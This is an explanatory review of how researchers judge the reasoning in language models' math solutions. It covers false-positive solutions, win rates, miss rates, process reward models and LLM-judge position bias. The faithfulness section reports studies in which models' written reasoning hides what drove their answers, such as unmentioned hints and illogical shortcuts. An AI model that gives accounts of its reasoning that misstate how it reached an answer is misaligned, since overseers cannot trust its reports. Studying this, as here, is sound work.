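# Measuring reasoning quality in math solutions beyond final-answer accuracy: win rates, miss rates and process reward model scores

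## Background: final answers, written steps and what is being judged

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, solve math problems by writing out a series of steps that ends in an answer. Researchers have mostly graded only the answer. But a solution can reach the correct answer even when its steps are wrong, unjustified or missing, so several research groups have looked for automatic ways to grade the steps as well. One method compares two solutions side by side (win rate). Another counts the steps that a solution leaves out (miss rate). A third uses a separate model, called a process reward model, to score each step.

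A model's *chain of thought* is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer. The name comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022). These Google researchers placed eight worked examples, with the steps written out, before each question, and the model imitated the format. Accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, rose from 16% to 47%. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer instead, it did about as well as with no reasoning. The technique has since become standard, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

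### Final-answer accuracy

*Final-answer accuracy* is the share of problems on which the model's last stated answer matches the known answer. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced an influential version of this test in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. Their dataset holds 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with every final answer in a box. A program compares the contents of the box with the answer key, using formatting rules to ignore harmless differences such as 0.5 versus 1/2. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) added algebra software that recognises 1/√3 and √3/3 as the same number in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, which introduced Google's mathematics model Minerva. They also stated that this kind of grading counts a solution as correct if its final answer matches, whatever the quality of the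 reasoning before it.

Final-answer accuracy became the standard measure for understandable reasons. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that comparing answers is efficient, inexpensive and fully automatic. It is also objective, because two graders with the same key and matching rules will always agree, while two people marking proofs may not. Keys do contain mistakes, and Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that corrections to benchmarks have changed headline scores and even rankings. Still, a person can find and fix a wrong key.

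Accuracy was also informative for a long time because models were bad at mathematics. Those that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, so nobody needed a finer measure. A year later, Minerva reached 50.3% on the same dataset when Lewkowycz and colleagues took its most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) dropped the easier competition problems from one olympiad-level collection because leading models had saturated them.

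Grading by final answer has two limitations, even on harder problems. It does not work for proofs, which have no single final answer to compare, and it ignores the steps before the answer. Every problem in the 2021 dataset came with a full written solution that could have supported a closer check, but these solutions were meant for teaching models, and grading used the boxed answer.

### One problem, two solutions

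One example problem in the study by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues of models that can run code is to find all sets of six consecutive positive integers in which the product of two, plus the product of two others, equals the product of the remaining two.

There are three such sets: {1, …, 6}, {2, …, 7} and {6, …, 11}. They work because 1·2 + 3·6 = 4·5, 2·5 + 3·6 = 4·7, and 6·9 + 7·8 = 10·11. The solution below proves the harder part, that there are no others.

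1. Call the numbers n, n+1, …, n+5.
2. The single product, alone on its side of the equation, is at most (n+4)(n+5), the product of the two largest numbers.
3. The other two products sum to at least n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2).
4. Hence n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2) ≤ (n+4)(n+5), which simplifies to n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0, or (n−6)(n+3) ≤ 0. So n ≤ 6.
5. Check each n from 1 to 6. Only 1, 2 and 6 work.
6. The sets are {1, …, 6}, {2, …, 7} and {6, …, 11}.

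The solution depends mostly on step 3. The sum is smallest when it uses the four smallest numbers, which can be paired in three ways. The pairings give 2n²+6n+6, 2n²+6n+3 and 2n²+6n+2, and step 3 uses the last. Step 5 is routine, though the values are close when n = 4, where 7·9 is 63 and 4·8 + 5·6 is 62.

Now suppose that a model with access to a computer writes something else. It calls the numbers n to n+5, as before. It then runs a script that tries all 15 ways of splitting the six numbers into pairs, for every n up to 1,000. The script prints the same three sets, and the model declares the list complete. (The limit of 1,000 is illustrative. In the original example Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a search of this kind, and wrote that the result "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".)

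A program that compares final answers passes both solutions, but only the six-step solution shows that no other sets exist. The search stops at n = 1,000, so it doesn't rule out more sets for larger n. A pattern that holds for many whole numbers can still fail. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41². In this case the search happens to find all three sets, which is enough for someone who only wants the list, but it doesn't explain why there are only three.

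The search solution's fault is that it gives no reason to stop searching, not that it uses a computer. With step 4 in place, a script that checked n = 1 to 6 would finish the proof as well as a person working by hand.

### False-positive solutions

The search solution is a *false-positive solution*, meaning that its final answer is right but its reasoning contains an invalid step or lacks an essential one. Lewkowycz and colleagues used the term this way in 2022. Wei and colleagues had already found two such solutions among 50 right answers they checked by hand.

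Later work lists the faults in more detail. Human annotators in the study by Wang and colleagues looked for jumps in the reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the output of one small model and sorted its false positives into six types. One type, "inductive overgeneralization", fits the search solution well because the model tests some cases and generalizes their pattern to all cases. Another is the "miracle step", where the right expression appears after a passage that does not lead to it.

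Researchers differ on which errors make a solution a false positive. Suppose a model computes x = −5 where the true value is 5, and the question asks for |x|. Mang and colleagues count this as a false positive, but Wang and colleagues allowed their annotators to overlook minor errors that don't affect the final answer. Two teams could therefore read the same solutions with equal care and report different numbers of flawed ones.

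### Validity, completeness and faithfulness

People who speak of the "quality" of a solution's reasoning may mean any of three properties besides a right answer. A solution can have one of these without the others.

*Validity* means that every step is free of errors in calculation and logic, following the definition in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024). *Completeness* means that no essential step is missing. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, explain how a solution can have one without the other. Deleting a step from a correct solution makes the next step seem unsupported, although it still follows from the question and the earlier steps. If the example above skipped steps 2 and 3 and went straight from naming the numbers to "n ≤ 6", every remaining statement would still be true and derivable, but the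 reader would have to work out the missing argument.

How much a solution may leave out depends on who is reading. Lee and Hockenmaier consider these judgments inherently subjective and mention a case in which two groups of annotators disagreed over whether a trivial step was necessary. Some graders do not separate omissions from errors. For example, the instructions for an LLM grader in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) list skipped steps as a reasoning flaw alongside logical and arithmetic errors.

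The search solution shows why it is hard to separate invalid steps from missing ones. Its flaw can fairly be described either as an invalid inference in the last sentence, from a thousand cases to all cases, or as a missing bound on n. A grader marking line by line will find that each statement about the script is true and will object only to the last sentence. A grader comparing the solution with the six-step one will notice at once that it has nothing corresponding to steps 2 to 4.

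A text is *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition, under which a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Many authors also use the word for agreement between a text and its source, which is closer to validity. Nwadike and colleagues describe a simple test of faithfulness, which is to change a step that should affect the result and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the written steps are weak evidence of what the model computed.

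There is a good deal of evidence that a model's written steps can differ from how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models frequently took their answer from a hint in the question and never mentioned the hint in their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also use clearly illogical shortcuts to simplify problems, even on ordinary prompts that aren't designed to trick them. Mang and colleagues made a model answer immediately, with no written steps. The right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates on 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark, so the model had some way to reach it without writing out steps. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also reviews findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get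 the answer. Nwadike and colleagues add that some tests understate faithfulness because they require a model to mention everything that influenced it.

A mathematical proof can be unfaithful to how the model found its answer and still be good, because anyone can check it without knowing where it came from. For example, a model might remember the three sets from its training data and then compose the six-step proof to go with them. The search solution may be an exact record of what the model did, but it is still worse than the six-step proof.

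Win rates, miss rates and process reward model scores are all based on the written text, so they don't test whether that text faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. Often the text is only the final write-up. Some models do much of their work in a long draft that the developer keeps hidden, and outside researchers usually can't access the internals of leading models either. A step missing from the write-up may have been in the draft. This hardly matters for judging whether a reader can follow and check the solution, since the reader also has only the write-up, but it matters more for anyone using these scores to study how a model thinks.

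### What each measure is for

The measures depend on three tools. An *LLM judge* is a language model instructed to grade or compare solutions in place of a human expert, who would be slower and more expensive. A *reference solution*, or gold solution, is a trusted step-by-step solution used as the standard, like the six steps above. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a solution. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained an early PRM on human labels that marked whether the steps so far were correct. They compared it with an outcome-supervised model, whose labels recorded only whether the final answer was correct.

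The same researchers argued that right answers deserve separate attention because a simple answer check removes bad reasoning only when it leads to a wrong answer. Students can still see bad reasoning that leads to a right one. The researchers therefore reported both the share of wrong answers and, separately, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step.

*Win rate* is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which a judge prefers the reasoning in one model's solution to that in another's. The other model is the *base model*, by which Fatahi Bayat and colleagues mean the same model without its tools. Win rate is a relative measure, so the winning solution may still be unsound.

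*Miss rate* is the fraction of steps in a reference solution that are absent from the solution being judged. Its weakness is its dependence on that reference. Because most problems have several good solutions, Xia and colleagues consider any single reference unreliable.

A PRM score estimates whether each step is correct and requires no reference solution, which makes it the most direct test of validity of the three measures. It is also the most likely to fail to flag the search solution, because a model that scores steps one at a time may detect no error in an argument whose main fault is missing steps.

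## How often correct answers come with flawed reasoning

Researchers usually report a *false-positive rate*, the share of solutions with the right final answer that have flawed reasoning. Published rates range from close to zero to more than 90% because the studies use different problems, models, graders and standards of rigour, so a rate makes sense only alongside the study's design. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and their rates may not hold for the stronger models of late 2026.

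### Early rates on competition problems

Lewkowycz and colleagues made an early estimate in 2022 for their model Minerva. They drew 100 random questions from MATH, a dataset of high-school competition problems, with 20 at each of its five difficulty levels, and read a mid-sized Minerva's solutions by hand. The false-positive rate was under 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5, the hardest. The overall rate was only 8% because they weighted each level by how often the model got the answer right, which favours the easier levels. With only 20 questions per level, the 30% represents at most six flawed solutions.

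Two years later, Xia and colleagues replaced the human readers with a model, ReasonEval. It gives each step a probability of being valid and uses the lowest probability as the solution's score. They counted a solution with a correct answer as a false positive if its score fell below 0.25. Automatic grading let them evaluate far more solutions, 100 per problem from each of ten models.

The false-positive rates ranged from 16.5% to 40.6%. They fell as accuracy rose, then levelled off at around 20%. For example, the largest version of WizardMath, a model specialised in mathematics, answered 18.7% of the problems correctly, and a newer version a tenth of its size answered 31.0%. Their false-positive rates were almost the same, at 16.5% and 16.7%. Xia and colleagues interpreted the plateau as a bottleneck in reasoning quality. But none of their ten models solved a third of the problems, so the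 plateau may not apply to stronger models.

The researchers also checked two of the models by hand and found rates of 29.2% and 28.3%, compared with 29.8% and 31.3% from ReasonEval. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they used the same human rates to help choose the 0.25 threshold.

Minerva's 8% and ReasonEval's 20% come from the same dataset. Minerva's accuracy of 27.6% was close to that of the best models in the later study, so ability can't explain much of the difference. One possible cause is that Lewkowycz and colleagues graded the model's single most likely solution, while Xia and colleagues graded random samples, which include more unusual solutions. The other is that the two studies had different graders.

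### Many attempts at the same problem

*Pass@N* and *Best-of-N* are two common ways to score a model's repeated attempts at a problem. Pass@N counts the problem as solved if any of N attempts ends in the right answer. Best-of-N uses a second model to pick the most promising attempt and grades only that one. Pass@N is more vulnerable to false positives, since each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

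Minerva reached the right answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of the problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues examined problems where its most common answer was wrong and only one attempt was right. They estimated that 30% of these single right answers were false positives, meaning that the reasoning was flawed, and that the true pass rate without false positives was above 68%.

Wang and colleagues studied the effect of repeated attempts more systematically in 2025. They tested general-purpose Llama models and mathematical Qwen models on three sets of problems: 100 from MATH, 100 from a harder olympiad collection, and 90 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Human annotators read the solutions that each selection method chose. Accuracy rose with the number of attempts, both before and after the annotators removed false positives, but the gap between the two figures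 persisted. Using a process reward model to guide the solution step by step did not close the gap either.

Judged by final answers, pass@N was far above best-of-N on the AIME problems, but the difference was much smaller once the annotators had removed false positives. Pass@N therefore includes some unsound solutions. Researchers often treat it as a ceiling on what a model could achieve with a perfect way to choose among its attempts, but even a perfect chooser would gain less than the figure suggests.

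The annotators also found higher false-positive rates on harder datasets, which matches Minerva's results by difficulty level. On AIME problems, a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a Llama model with 70 billion, mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Wang and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and its successors.

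Mang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with rewards for correct final answers only. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME, the model reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of them. The figure fell to 26.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro also checked the reasoning. So for roughly half of the problems the model appeared to solve, Gemini accepted none of its solutions.

### Requiring a full proof

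Some researchers have asked models for complete arguments and graded them as proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest such effort with human graders. It contains 5,062 solutions by six models to 1,010 competition problems. The 13 graders had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked each proof as correct or incorrect and gave a reason, following written guidelines on how much a proof could leave out and how many small slips it could contain before it failed. They also saw a list of possible faults from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had instructions not to give a verdict. When two graders marked the same proof, they agreed about nine times in ten.

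One part of the corpus measures the gap between final-answer accuracy and proof correctness, using 112 problems from MathArena, a collection of 2025 competition problems with final answers. The researchers kept only solutions with the right answer, asking the model again when its answer was wrong, and graders then judged the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but when a correct proof was also required, Gemini lost about 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

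Dekoninck and colleagues also report that 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. About 40% of o3's right answers came with a flawed proof if that figure covers only problems with right answers, or about 30% if it covers all problems. A ranking by final answers would have put the three models close together.

Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the corpus contained a statement that the model could not solve the problem. o3 produced all but five of these, so its larger gap does not seem to come from being less likely to admit failure than the other models.

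Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, found a much wider gap. They turned inequality proofs, which normally have no final answer, into questions that have one. Some ask which sign, such as ≥ or <, belongs between two expressions. Others ask for the best possible constant, such as the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b.

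The largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b is 2. A solver can find this without a proof, because a = b = 1 shows that C cannot exceed 2, and a few more trials suggest that 2 always works. Proving it also requires noticing that a + b − 2√(ab) equals (√a − √b)² and so is never negative. Questions like this are prone to false positives, in which the final answer is correct but the reasoning is flawed or incomplete.

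The IneqMath benchmark has 200 new olympiad-level test problems written by medallists. The researchers gave them to 29 models and asked for "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps". Five LLM judges graded each solution. One checked the final answer, and each of the other four looked for one kind of flaw: a general claim that rests on special cases, a gap in the logic, a decimal approximation where the argument needs an exact value, or an arithmetic mistake. A solution had to pass all five checks. The table gives results for four models. The last column is the share of right answers that failed at least one of the four checks on the steps.

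| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Right answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

Grok 3 mini had the highest final-answer accuracy of the 29 models, but its accuracy fell by 65.5 percentage points when the judges also checked its steps. Logical gaps were the most common flaw, appearing on average in 85.0% of a model's solutions, including those with wrong answers. On average, 59.7% of solutions generalised from special cases, 26.9% misused approximations and only 6.8% contained arithmetic mistakes.

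These figures are uncertain partly because the judges make mistakes. Against human labels on a small development set, the judges averaged an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means no false alarms and no missed errors, but the arithmetic judge scored only 0.80. One objection is enough to fail a solution, so false alarms from the four step judges add up.

The second is the 10,000-token limit on reasoning models' output in the main comparison (tokens are short pieces of text). This lowered the scores of models that reason at length. With a higher limit, o3 rose from 21.0% to about 31%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.0% in the main comparison but 43% in a separate test on 40 of the problems. The limit does not explain every low score, since o1 scored 8.0% with either 5,000 or 40,000 tokens.

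### Right answers with very low process scores

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, scored solutions from 0 to 10 instead of pass or fail. They wrote 150 problems on logic, number theory and similar subjects, and for each listed the assertions that a correct solution needs, usually about five. Fourteen models produced 2,100 solutions, and Gemini 3 Pro marked each step valid or invalid by comparing it with the list. Of the 996 solutions with the right answer, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less. The researchers call these "lucky guesses".

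The 6.6% depends on how the score is calculated, so it is not a false-positive rate in the usual sense. The score starts as the share of valid steps, scaled to 10. A solution then loses up to 3 points if it has many more or fewer steps than the reference, and up to 5 points for its first error, with a larger deduction for earlier errors. A solution with only valid steps can't score below 7, so each of the 66 had at least one step that the judge rejected.

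The cutoff is fairly arbitrary. A five-step solution whose only invalid step is the first scores 8 − 5 = 3 and counts as a lucky guess. If the only invalid step is the last, the penalty is smaller, and a solution of normal length is not counted. The share of right answers with any invalid step is therefore probably higher than 6.6%. The judge's scores also correlated only moderately with those of human graders (0.64).

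### Kinds of flaw

The rate of flawed solutions does not measure how serious the flaws are. Mang and colleagues examined this in the most detail, as groundwork for a training reward that penalises such flaws. They combined automatic sorting with a review by four annotators, who read correct-answer solutions that the team's small Qwen3 model wrote for problems from four competition collections. The table lists their six types of flaw, with an example and the number of cases for each.

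| Type of flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Over-generalising from cases | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that it is always even | 21 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | Takes f(f(n)) to be n² when f(n) = n, in a step that the answer does not depend on | 15 |
| Unchecked condition | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, though the solution turns out to be x = 2 | 34 |
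| Unproven assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true of the largest one | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle step | Writes x = 1003 after confused working that does not lead to it | 21 |

These flaws differ a lot in seriousness. One extra line often fixes an unchecked condition, the most common type, and a lenient teacher might not deduct a mark for it. Cancelling the 6s can't be fixed, because the method is wrong and happens to work for only a few fractions.

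One solution can also contain several types of error. In one case the task was to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. The model tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair with no derivation (a miracle step). It checked this pair only for n = 1 (over-generalising), then made the f(f(n)) mistake from the table while arguing that no other pair works.

The test in which Mang and colleagues made the model answer without written steps may help explain where the right expression in a miracle step comes from. On problems where the model's solutions had contained miracle steps, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates in 83% of cases, compared with 63% on problems with other kinds of false positive. So the model was more likely to have the answer available in advance on the problems where its written solutions jumped to it.

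The researchers considered four explanations:

- The problems might be easy enough to solve without written steps. This is unlikely, because the model solved fewer than 20% of such competition problems on a first attempt even with written reasoning.
- The model might be guessing. But AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. Olympiad answers can be formulas or functions, which are harder still to guess.
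- The model might be estimating the answer from cues in the question. Its candidates did depend on the problem, but they were widely spread. For one problem with the answer 809, they ranged from 404 to 1,518. It also did about as well on olympiad problems, where estimates should help less.
- The model might have memorised answers from its training data without a derivation to go with them.

They consider memorisation a likely contributor but acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation. A more direct test would use problems written after the model was trained, so that it could not have seen the answers.

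Stronger models make the same kinds of error. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which every right answer from their small model had been a false positive, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. GPT-5 had 4 false positives among 29 right answers (14%), Gemini 2.5 Pro had 8 among 27 (30%), Claude Sonnet 4 had 11 among 26 (42%) and o4-mini had 12 among 25 (48%). Because these questions were likely to produce false positives, the percentages overstate the models' false positive rates on ordinary problems.

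### Why the rates differ

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an "extremely low" rate of right answers with invalid reasoning for every model they tried, which seems to contradict most other results. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the models' solutions with reference solutions on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. They attribute the low rate to math problems having so many possible answers that it is hard to reach the right one by bad reasoning.

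In a contrasting test, models had to say which of two chatbot responses was better and explain why. Random guessing would be right half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed explanation for 26% of its correct choices, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%.

Guessable answers explain why this task is so different from mathematics, but they explain less of the variation within mathematics. On IneqMath, accuracy fell by an average of 42.9 percentage points on questions that ask for a constant, compared with 33.5 on multiple-choice questions. This suggests that a short list of options is not the main problem. A model can find many of the constants by trying special values, even when the range of possible answers is large. It may also have memorised the answer.

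Difficulty probably explains more. A model that can solve a problem properly is less likely to use a shortcut. Minerva's false-positive rate rose from under 5% on the easiest problems to 30% on the hardest, and human annotations from 2025 showed the same pattern across datasets. Zheng and colleagues note that by 2026 leading models had nearly perfect scores on many older benchmarks. Finding very few false positives from such models on MATH-500 is therefore unsurprising and consistent with high rates on olympiad problems.

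How often reasoning is judged flawed also depends on the standard of rigour. Annotators in Wang et al. (2025) could ignore harmless slips, and graders for the Open Proof Corpus allowed some omissions, but in IneqMath a single gap was enough to fail a solution.

Such choices can change which model looks better. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3's correct answers had flawed reasoning more often than o4-mini's. In IneqMath, 43% of o3's correct answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 76% of o4-mini's. The length limit may have helped o3 on IneqMath, because the problems it finished were probably the easier ones.

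*The judge* is the hardest factor to isolate, since no study changed only the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro found almost no false positives on MATH-500 but a great many in the work of Mang and colleagues, so the choice of model can't be the whole explanation. Mang and colleagues gave it their list of flaws to look for, while in the 2026 study it compared each solution with a reference. A judge with a list of flaws will probably notice more of them, but may also raise more false alarms. Mang and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.90 for their version against expert annotators. The 2026 study tested Gemini's accuracy on 49 explanations from the chatbot task, so it is unknown how many flawed math solutions it missed.

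## Win rate: comparing a solution with the base model's

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used win rates to study how a code interpreter, a tool that lets a model run Python programs, affects a model's reasoning. They compared each model's solutions with those of its base model, which had no interpreter, and used GPT-5 as the judge.

### The procedure

1. The model solves a problem once with the interpreter and once without it.
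2. The researchers put the two solutions in random order and label them A and B.
3. The judge scores each solution from 0 to 5 for the severity of four kinds of error, with a short reason for each score. *Logic* covers fallacies and unjustified leaps. *Assumption* covers unproven or incorrect assumptions that undermine later steps. *Creativity* covers a wrong or unoriginal strategy. *Algebra/arithmetic* covers serious miscalculations.
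4. The judge averages each solution's four scores.
5. The solution with the lower average wins. If the averages are equal, the judge picks the solution with clearer reasoning.
6. The researchers count the wins over all the problems.

They compared only solutions with the right final answer. The base model's win rate is then:

win rate = comparisons that the base model's solution wins ÷ all comparisons

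Every comparison has exactly one winner, so the tool-using version's win rate is 100% minus the base model's.

The table shows how a judge might score the two solutions to the problem about six consecutive integers. The scores are illustrative.

| Error type | Six-step solution | Search solution |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1 | 4 |
| Assumption | 0 | 3 |
| Creativity | 0 | 3 |
| Algebra/arithmetic | 0 | 0 |
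| Average | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The six-step solution loses a point for logic because step 3 doesn't explain why its pairing gives the smallest sum. The search solution gets a 4 for logic because it generalizes from a thousand cases to all cases. It also assumes that larger numbers give no further sets, and it uses a search where the problem needs a bound on n. Its arithmetic is correct. The six-step solution has the lower average and counts as one win for the base model.

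### Reading the number

The largest gap in the base model's favour was for GPT-4.1-mini, whose version without tools won 58.6% of comparisons, against 41.4% for the version with tools, a difference of 17.2 percentage points. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also express the gap as a ratio, with the base model winning 41.5% more often (58.6 ÷ 41.4 = 1.415). That figure is correct but easy to misread as a gap of 41.5 percentage points, which would need win rates of about 71% and 29%.

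A win rate of 50% means that neither version has an advantage, so 58.6% is only 8.6 points above even. A win rate also measures only relative quality. If the base model searched up to n = 10,000 and the tool-using version stopped at 1,000, a judge might reasonably prefer the longer search, but neither solution would prove anything. If both solutions were complete proofs, one would still be counted as the loser.

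For the same reason, win rates can't be used to rank different models. A model whose base version wins 58.6% of the time may reason better or worse than one whose base version wins 54%, because each was compared with a different opponent.

The forced choice between A and B also hides ties. Suppose the base model's reasoning is better on 17.2% of the problems and there is no difference on the other 82.8%. If the judge splits those evenly, the base model wins 17.2% + 41.4% = 58.6% of comparisons. The win rate would be the same if the judge saw a clear difference on every problem and preferred the base model's reasoning on 58.6% of them. The tool rarely affects the quality of the reasoning in the first case but nearly always does in the second, sometimes for the better.

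A third option, "equal", would distinguish these cases. Researchers could then report wins, losses and ties separately, or count each tie as half a win for each side. The prompt in this study doesn't offer this option, but the judge's output includes all eight scores, so anyone with the raw output could count how often the averages were equal or nearly equal.

### Equal weights

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues adapted the rubric from an earlier evaluation of models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Their version gives the four kinds of error equal weight, which can produce odd results.

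Suppose the judge treats the search solution's missing bound purely as an error of logic, and so gives it 4 for logic and 0 in the other three categories, for an average of 1.0. Suppose also that the six-step solution doesn't justify its choice of pairing in step 3 and miscalculates 7·9 as 64 while checking n = 4, an error that doesn't affect the conclusion. A strict judge might give it 1 for logic, 2 for assumption, 0 for creativity and 2 for algebra. Its average is then 1.25, so it loses to the search solution, which never proves its main claim. Even the worst possible score in one category, a 5, adds only 1.25 to the average.

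The same example shows a second problem, which is that the categories overlap. An unjustified leap usually rests on an unproven assumption and often reflects a poor strategy, so a logical gap may count several times, while an arithmetic slip normally counts once. The search solution averaged 2.5 in the table but averages 1.0 here, although its text is the same. The difference is whether the judge counts the missing bound in three categories or in one. Counting logical gaps more than once may partly correct for the equal weights, but only if the judge does it consistently.

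One alternative is to compare the worst category first. The search solution would then score 4 and the flawed proof 2, so the proof would win. Xia and colleagues' ReasonEval similarly scores a solution by its least valid step. However, this approach treats a solution with one serious flaw the same as a solution with four.

Judges may also depart from the rubric. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a judge's scores on the stated criteria explain its overall verdict. It found severe inconsistencies in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to compare chatbots. The maths prompt gives judges less room to depart from the rubric because it sets a rule for turning scores into a verdict. A program could also recompute the averages and flag any verdict that breaks the rule.

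### What pairing cancels

Comparing two solutions to the same problem controls for how hard that problem is to write up rigorously. If solutions were scored separately, a model that happened to get more of the harder problems would look worse.

Pairing also reduces the effect of a judge's general severity. If a strict judge adds one point to every solution's average, the difference between the two averages stays the same, and so does the winner. Pairing also reduces the effect of a judge's bias towards one company's models. GPT-5 might score solutions by OpenAI models better than those by Google models, but both solutions in a pair come from one model, so this bias should affect them equally.

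The cancellation is only partial. Scores can't go below 0, so a very lenient judge may give both solutions 0, and the tie-break then decides the result. More importantly, pairing cancels only what the two solutions share. If access to a code interpreter makes solutions shorter, or fills them with sentences about scripts and outputs, a judge's preference for a certain length or style can still affect the result. The order of the solutions may also affect the judgment.

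### Position bias

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour a solution because of where it appears in the prompt. The standard test is to run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and check whether the judge picks the same solution both times or the same position.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported an early test of this kind. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, to get two similar answers, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. All three judges had a strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer.

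*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 15 judges. It illustrates the problem with two solutions to the sum 1 + … + 100. One gives only the answer, 5050, and the other also shows the calculation (1 + 100) · 100/2. An imagined judge picks whichever solution comes second, ignoring the only real difference between them, which is whether the calculation is shown.

On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions that includes some mathematics, the judges picked the same winner in both orders 57% to 82% of the time. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most consistent. When the researchers repeated some comparisons in the same order, the strongest judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time, so the reversals were mostly caused by the order rather than random variation. The direction of the bias was less predictable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no overall preference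 for either position on MT-Bench, but clearly favoured the second position on software-development tasks.

Some newer judges still have position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Reasoning models tended to have less bias, but GPT-5.4-mini, at 1.3 points, had far less than the full GPT-5.4. Two of the most biased judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also among the most repeatable. Running such a judge several times with the answers in the same order would make its verdicts look dependable but would not reduce the bias.

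Order can matter even when the gap is near zero, since a judge could favour the first position on half of the questions and the second on the other half. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports signs of this in a small study of 29 questions. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the first answer won on 17 questions and didn't win on the other 12, a difference that could easily be chance. But on 24 of the 29 questions, the judge had a statistically significant preference for one position. A better measure is the share of verdicts that change when the order is swapped. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), this share ranged from 24% to 53% across four judges under forced choice.

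Fatahi Bayat and colleagues randomised the order, citing Shi and colleagues. This prevents position bias from systematically helping one version, but it still pulls the win rate towards 50%. Suppose that the order decides a fraction *f* of the comparisons, and that the base model wins a fraction *p* of the rest. Random order splits the first group evenly, so:

observed win rate = (1 − f) · p + f/2

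With an observed win rate of 58.6%, *p* is about 64% if *f* = 40% and about 61% if *f* = 24%. These values of *f* are illustrative, because GPT-5's rate on these maths problems could be quite different, but position bias would still make the gap between the two versions look smaller than it is.

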